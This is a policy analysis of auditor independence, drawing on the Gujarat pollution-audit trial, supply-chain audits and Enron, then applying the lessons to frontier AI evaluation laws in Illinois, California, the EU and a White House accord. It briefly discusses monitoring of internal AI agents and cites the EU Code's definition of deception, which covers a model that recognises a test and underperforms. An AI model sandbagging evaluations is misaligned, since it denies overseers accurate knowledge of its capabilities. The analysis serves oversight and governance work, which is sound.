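Auditors in the old system typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Audits were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show that a plant complied with the limit for a given pollutant. Faulty instruments are a poor explanation, because they would produce errors in both directions, and the readings would not cluster just below the limit. Auditors also gave the most false readings for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty.

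The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths. By the end, auditors' readings were, on average, not significantly lower than the back-checks. The improvement also appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by individual auditors who worked under both systems, so the reform did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. The fall in actual pollution was about as large as the rise in reported pollution. It was greatest for the water pollutants that the Board watched most closely, and came only from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of a costly penalty. The trial measured an improvement in the outcome itself, which few studies of audits do. But the plants were responding to a regulator that could punish them, and truthful reports might have changed little without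 such a regulator.

### What the trial cannot separate

Because chance decided which plants entered the new system, the trial is strong evidence that the whole package caused the improvement. It can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues describe auditors as weighing future business against the risk of losing their licence, and a simplified version of this reasoning shows why the parts are hard to separate. Let V be the value to the auditor of working with the company again, p the amount by which an honest bad report lowers the chance of that, q the probability that someone catches a lenient report, and L what the auditor then loses. Leniency pays when

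pV > qL

Random assignment brings p close to zero, since the plant no longer decides which auditor returns. Back-checks raise q, and accuracy pay raises L. The trial changed all three. Assignment alone might have failed, because an unchecked auditor on a fixed fee can save effort by inventing the readings. Back-checks with heavy penalties might have worked even if plants had kept choosing their auditors. The draft presents evidence that accuracy pay itself helped, but it is weaker because it comes from a comparison over time rather than random selection.

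According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, the Board reformed its audits in January 2015 in response to the findings. 3ie's summary of the new rules mentions random assignment and double-checking, but not the central pool or pay for accuracy. A permanent state programme may also supervise auditors less closely than a research team does. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other countries or to industries such as finance.

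### What makes factory auditors stricter

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after the researchers accounted for the factory's number of previous audits. Training courses in auditing skills were associated with more reported violations, but graduate degrees made no clear difference. More experienced teams also reported more, though each extra year of experience added less. All-female teams reported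 6 percent more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 percent more. Surprise visits had no statistically clear effect.

These comparisons are less conclusive than the trial because nobody assigned payment or auditors at random. Short and colleagues did compare audits of the same factory, and their interviews suggested that a factory's record did not determine who paid. But without back-checks, they couldn't show that the stricter teams were right.

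The 8 percent effect is modest compared with the false readings in Gujarat, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories auditors would visit and who would pay. A factory that pays an auditor it cannot easily replace has less power over that auditor than a plant in Gujarat had. This explanation is tentative because the two studies measured different things, but it is a reason to worry at least as much about who chooses the auditor as about who pays.

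*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) argues that its findings support rotating auditors and not letting the audited organisation pay them. Rotation would be difficult in frontier AI because few people have the skills. It would also lose useful knowledge, since METR could criticise Anthropic's later risk reports partly because it knew the earlier ones. Rotating individual evaluators within an organisation would preserve some of that knowledge, and it fits the evidence better because the study examined returning individuals, not returning firms.

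### Credit ratings and Enron

The same incentive has caused trouble in finance. Duflo and colleagues note that 80 percent of the collateralised debt obligations (investments built from pools of loans) that Standard & Poor's rated AAA in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. The collapsing market would have caused some of these downgrades even if the ratings had been honest. Duflo and colleagues also cite a more telling study by Strobl and Xia, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

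Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. It ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit, but still let companies hire their own auditors.

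Stanciuc reported that Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate its models, is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A limit on consulting fees would not address that relationship, because the evaluator is a major customer of the company it evaluates.

### Remedies for frontier AI

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has also endorsed this idea. The table compares the main proposals with the parts of the Gujarat reform.

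| Remedy | Developer no longer chooses the auditor | Developer no longer pays the auditor directly | Someone checks or rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Only if the fund selects auditors | Yes | Only if the fund pays for repeat audits |
| Compulsory levy | Not by itself | Yes | Not by itself |
| Public assignment | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Philanthropic funding | No | Yes | Not by itself |
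| Audits for insurers | Yes, if the insurer selects | Possibly | Partly, because a careless audit can cost the insurer money |

Koivula and Tlaie offer the most developed plan for a pool. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each of the top companies would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for several AAL-2 audits, which cost an estimated $1 million or more each. But Anthropic's planned investment in the Accenture partnership is much larger, averaging at least $200 million a year. A developer could therefore contribute to the pool, spend far more on evaluators of its own choice, and publicise their work instead.

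Contributions are voluntary under the plan, so a company that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying. A government could prevent this by making the contributions a levy. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to launch the fund. The Forum has the necessary contacts, but its members are the companies whose audits the fund would pay for, so the independence of the fund's managers is especially important.

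Having a government body assign the auditor comes closest to the central change in Gujarat. The body could draw at random among evaluators qualified for a particular question, provided there were at least two. A draw from all evaluators would make little sense because one may specialise in biological weapons and another in scheming. Certification alone would not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors were certified when they filed false readings. For the same reason, licensed verification bodies warrant caution if developers can choose among them.

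Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. AI evaluators need staff to explain systems and find records, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could sample waste water without much help from the plant.

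Philanthropy already pays for much of the work, sometimes in large sums. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. But donors may have their own interests. Protos also described but did not verify a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that wealth from Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps support METR. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The allegation illustrates Bak-Coleman's doubt that placing a charity between companies and evaluators is enough to remove influence, though it doesn't show that a donor influenced a review.

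Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate audits, because they pay if an insured company causes harm. Germany's technical inspection associations began this way. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a group to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for AI companies that undergo credible assessments. They concede that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, and that the incentive depends on laws that make developers liable for harm. Insurers would also have no financial reason to look for catastrophic risks that their policies exclude.

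### Wanting to be let back in

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Evaluators would still have this worry if companies didn't pay them, because they need access to do their work, keep their expertise current and show donors that their work matters. Even an evaluator who cares only about safety may soften a report, believing that keeping access will prevent more harm.

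Suppose that returning to a developer is worth $1 million in fees and another $1 million in access, and that a harsh report halves the chance of returning. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone catches a lenient report, at a cost to the evaluator of $4 million, then

pV = 0.5 × 2 = $1 million

qL = 0.05 × 4 = $0.2 million

If a donor or a pool takes over the fee, pV falls to 0.5 × $1 million, or $0.5 million, and leniency is still profitable. It stops being profitable only if a harsh report reduces the evaluator's chance of returning by less than 20 percentage points, or if the chance of detection exceeds 12.5 percent. An honest evaluator may refuse to be lenient anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell which evaluators would.

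In Gujarat, a plant could not refuse a strict auditor, because the law required an audit and auditors were assigned at random. A fund for frontier AI could pay auditors generously and still let developers decline to invite strict ones. Koivula and Tlaie partly address this problem by proposing sanctions against companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. Their fund would also choose the assessors, making it harder for a developer to replace one for being strict.

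### A pollutant reading and a judgement about a model

The Gujarat reform depended on repeatable measurements. Each pollutant had a legal limit and each plant had fixed sampling points, so a second team could take the same reading. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch would not prove that an auditor had lied, but a consistent gap across hundreds of plants was hard to explain innocently. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so the same method would take far longer to expose a lenient auditor.

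An AI auditor's conclusion that safeguards are adequate can't be checked against an accepted true value, so a bonus can't be based on its accuracy. If the fund paid auditors for agreeing with a second auditor, both would have a reason to give the conventional answer. An auditor can also be lenient without stating anything false, by choosing an easy test, narrowing the scope or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement. A back-check that repeats the test would miss all of these. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. This would help if the developer's redactions leave enough to judge.

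Some claims about AI are closer to a pollutant reading. Examples include the share of internal use that a monitor covered last month and how often a specified version of a model refused a fixed set of requests. A second evaluator could repeat these checks without notice if the developer had kept the logs and the model version. A pool could pay for these repeat checks now and reward auditors whose figures they confirm. It would have to judge the auditors' broader conclusions by the quality of their reasoning.

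## Laws and agreements that call for frontier AI audits

Frontier developers can usually still decline an audit, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which had to admit an auditor because a court had ordered audits. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has regulated auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code agree to outside testing of their most advanced models. Six technology companies made a looser promise to the White House in September 2026.

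### What each text provides

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records five votes against it in the Senate. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the two California laws, both final on 9 September 2026. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), dates from July 2025. The National Law Review describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed on 29 September 2026.

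| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The six companies that signed |
| Criteria | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | State law, and industry standards where they exist | The Code, and risk limits that the signatory defines | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
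| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The audited company, on the same condition | The signatory arranges it; the evaluator must not depend on the signatory financially | Left open |
| Guaranteed access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | None, but the auditor must report gaps in access | The Commission can demand source code for its own evaluations | None |
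| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | Details about auditors, not their findings | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Nothing required |
| After a bad audit | The state can sue over breaches, for up to $1 million at first and $3 million later | Nothing automatic | The Commission can open enforcement proceedings under the AI Act | A board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problems |

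### What an Illinois auditor has to check

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of model weights, and the risks of internal use. The Act sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards, and a developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer therefore writes most of the audit criteria, as in Anthropic's reviews.

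The audit covers everything in the section of the Act that requires it, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban gives an auditor more scope than the other requirements do. If a developer announces that a model poses very little risk, a conscientious auditor has a legal reason to examine the evidence. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Reports of safety incidents to the state fall under a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer filed them.

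The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, Goodfire can't audit Anthropic, though it could audit OpenAI. Accenture is a harder case because the Act doesn't define "financial interest", which may mean only shares or may also cover a joint business group. An accounting firm with no AI specialists can qualify if it has experience contracting with others who do.

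The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the report. A company that hired its auditor late that year might publish nothing until 2029.

### One Illinois audit done in two ways

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to monitoring all internal use of its models. Twenty teams use an unreleased model as a coding agent, but three switched the monitor off because it slowed their work, so it covered 17 of the 20 teams, or 85 percent. The company has also told the public that it monitors its agents closely. The table shows how two auditors could apply the same words of the Act.

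| Words in the Act | Audit done to the minimum | Audit done to its full purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "materials reasonably necessary" | The framework, policies and approval forms, read on the company's premises | Also the monitor's logs, records of computing use, and access for testing the monitor |
| "detailed assessment" of internal controls | A description of each control and who is responsible for it | A test in which the auditor plants forbidden actions and counts how many the monitor catches |
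| "material deviations" | Three teams are too few to mention | Three teams broke an explicit promise, and the report explains why |
| "substantially complied" | Yes, since the policy exists and most teams follow it | No, since the promise covered all internal use |
| "materially false or misleading statement" | Management says it spoke in good faith | The auditor compares the public claim with the logs |

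The first auditor might never learn about the three teams, because policies and approval forms wouldn't mention them. This auditor never accesses a model, so the audit wouldn't meet even AAL-1, the lowest of the proposed assurance levels. Yet it would be hard to show that the audit violates the Act. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", much as the Digital Services Act sets none for "frequently". "Materials" most naturally means documents, and the Act doesn't mention interviews or access to models. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy anything.

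The second auditor relies on the same words but has to win disputes over what they mean. If the company refuses to provide logs, the auditor can argue that they are reasonably necessary for a detailed assessment of the company's controls. The Act doesn't specify who settles the disagreement, but it requires the report to describe the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a reader could see that the first auditor had looked only at documents.

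Neither auditor has to decide whether the framework is good enough. If the framework had promised to monitor only agents with internet access, and the three teams' agents had none, even the thorough auditor would find full compliance. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This could raise the minimum if evaluators agree on what those are for frontier AI, but they haven't yet.

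The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and the report, and it can redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity or public safety. The developer could argue that a gap in monitoring is a cybersecurity matter. The attorney general, the only official who can sue, also receives the redacted version, and the Act allows the same redactions when the attorney general asks for access to the report. But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

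Failing to follow one's own framework is a violation in itself, so the second audit could lead to a penalty. For the smallest company covered, the maximum for a first violation is

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2 percent of annual revenue

The maximum fine for skipping the audit altogether is the same, and is about what an AAL-2 audit would cost. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit may deter a company more than the fine.

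### California's rules for auditors

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces much of the Illinois Act to earlier laws in California and New York. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and its new laws deal with the people who might check whether developers do so.

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. Applicants propose their own tests and metrics. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor work. Each organisation reports yearly on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what its audits found.

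SB 813 could still influence lawsuits over harm from an AI system, because it makes the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Those standards will come partly from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. The provision applies whatever the audit's result, so a judge could give a company some credit for a poor audit, which is close to what Lauren Edelman found with grievance procedures in discrimination cases. But because the audit is "not conclusive", the judge can also examine the audit itself, and a plaintiff could presumably use an unfavourable report.

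AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Anthropic followed its framework could count as such an audit, because California law requires Anthropic to follow it. A study of what a model can do probably would not count.

The independence rules close two of the gaps Joe Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. For 12 months after leaving a company, they may not audit matters they had material responsibility for there. An auditor also may not assess a system it helped build. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead if they meet certain conditions.

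The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. But most people who might complain about a careless audit will never see the report. Illinois requires publication but has no register of auditors and no procedure for disciplining them.

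According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Newsom also asked his expert group whether California should require the most powerful developers to have embedded evaluators. The group was due to report in November 2026.

### When the EU Code requires outside evaluation

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show compliance with the binding AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

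According to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix to the Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's glossary supports this reading, since it connects that appendix with the rules for comparing models.

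The developer makes the first comparison, and models with similar test scores can still differ in an important way. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra at evading DNA screening, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far fewer requests with the classifiers off. A developer that compared only capability scores could have claimed an exemption and missed this fault. The Code's definition of a similar model also covers "propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave, so the developer should have to compare refusals too.

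The second exemption could apply often in a field with a few dozen organisations. Its effect will depend on how hard the Commission's AI Office expects companies to look, and whether it accepts a company's claim that nobody was available when the company had offered two weeks and little access.

The Code is more specific than the American texts about what makes a test good. Results should be reproducible, and companies should document how the test setting differs from real use. Its definition of deception includes cases where a model recognises a test and underperforms. These provisions address the measurement problem directly, though they don't supply the missing methods. The Code covers tests of models and doesn't require an outside audit of the whole company. Developers must keep detailed records, but they give them to the AI Office only on request.

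The Commission can also evaluate models itself, in which case the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. A draft regulation of March 2026 would allow access to model weights and to everything the company's employees can see, and would let the Commission make a company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomes these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, but objects that the draft doesn't require the Commission to publish any results and that its conflict-of-interest check covers only the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency's check covers three years.

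Uuk nevertheless wants to let evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified. They would have to cut current ties and stay out of the industry for a year afterwards. This would relax the rules on past employment while experts are scarcest. It would also limit the hope of a future industry job, and that hope gives evaluators a more direct reason to be lenient than past employment does.

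### The White House Accord and federal law

The accord has four layers. Companies should control their models during training and use, and have an internal team check the controls. They should have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work, and give the reports to an independent board committee, which should make sure someone fixes the problems. The Illinois Act has no comparable duty to fix what an auditor finds, although a company that keeps breaking its framework risks further penalties.

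The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define independence, set qualifications or require publication. Accenture's work for Anthropic and Transluce's work for OpenAI could both satisfy it, despite having very different terms. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn these steps into law.

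A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would put testing requirements into federal law. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September 2026, and the Republican Jay Obernolte also supports it, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Illinois would let a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules required audits at least as strict. The accord would not qualify because it imposes no requirements.

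### Whether licensed verifiers would compete on leniency

Some people want governments to license private verifiers and let them compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this would separate factual questions about safety from political ones. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023. In Scholl's summary, the government sets the safety outcomes, and a verifier that fails to secure them can lose its licence. Developers that choose to join get partial protection from lawsuits. Competition should reward verifiers that find better ways to measure safety. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers without dropping them as clients.

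Scholl expects competition to produce the cheapest and fastest audit that the rules allow. Customers may not object, he says, because they bear only part of the harm if a system fails. Penalties are also small. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the pressure to please clients, but Scholl notes that it would also remove the competition meant to drive innovation.

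SB 813 doesn't really test this system, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. An earlier version, analysed in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, included a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither, and it doesn't protect audited companies from lawsuits, so a lenient verifier has less to offer them than Scholl feared. Freedman's hope of keeping politics away from the facts also looks doubtful, because the legislature removed the standard before any verifier could apply it.

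Scholl's prediction fits Illinois better. Developers there must buy an audit every year, but they choose the auditor, and nobody licenses or inspects auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the results, so a company can't pay more for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. The main safeguard is the published description of the auditor's method, which other evaluators can use to criticise a shallow audit. None of the texts assigns auditors at random, which worked in Gujarat as part of a larger package of reforms.

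### Whether a legal duty improves an audit

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models just for show, to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy's warning about minimal compliance conflicts with this view, but both may be right about different requirements. Illinois makes it hard for a developer to avoid an audit or hide that it failed one, but does much less to ensure that the audit is thorough. Vague terms and management's definitions caused similar problems for New York's hiring law and Europe's platform audits.

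O'Shaughnessy's warning also applies to the framework itself. Illinois penalises developers for breaking their commitments, but doesn't penalise them for committing to little. A company that commits to monitoring all internal use takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer commitment avoids. Anthropic and its competitors therefore have a reason to make their frameworks less specific before the audits begin in 2028. They would have to publish the changes, so anyone could compare the versions to check.

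Staff may become more guarded too, since what they tell an auditor could help the attorney general sue their employer. The Act protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An engineer who knew about the three unmonitored teams would have clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the auditor. Other whistleblower law might cover the conversation, but few engineers will want to take that risk. Adding auditors to the list would make a legally required audit more useful, and it wouldn't require agreement on how to measure risk.
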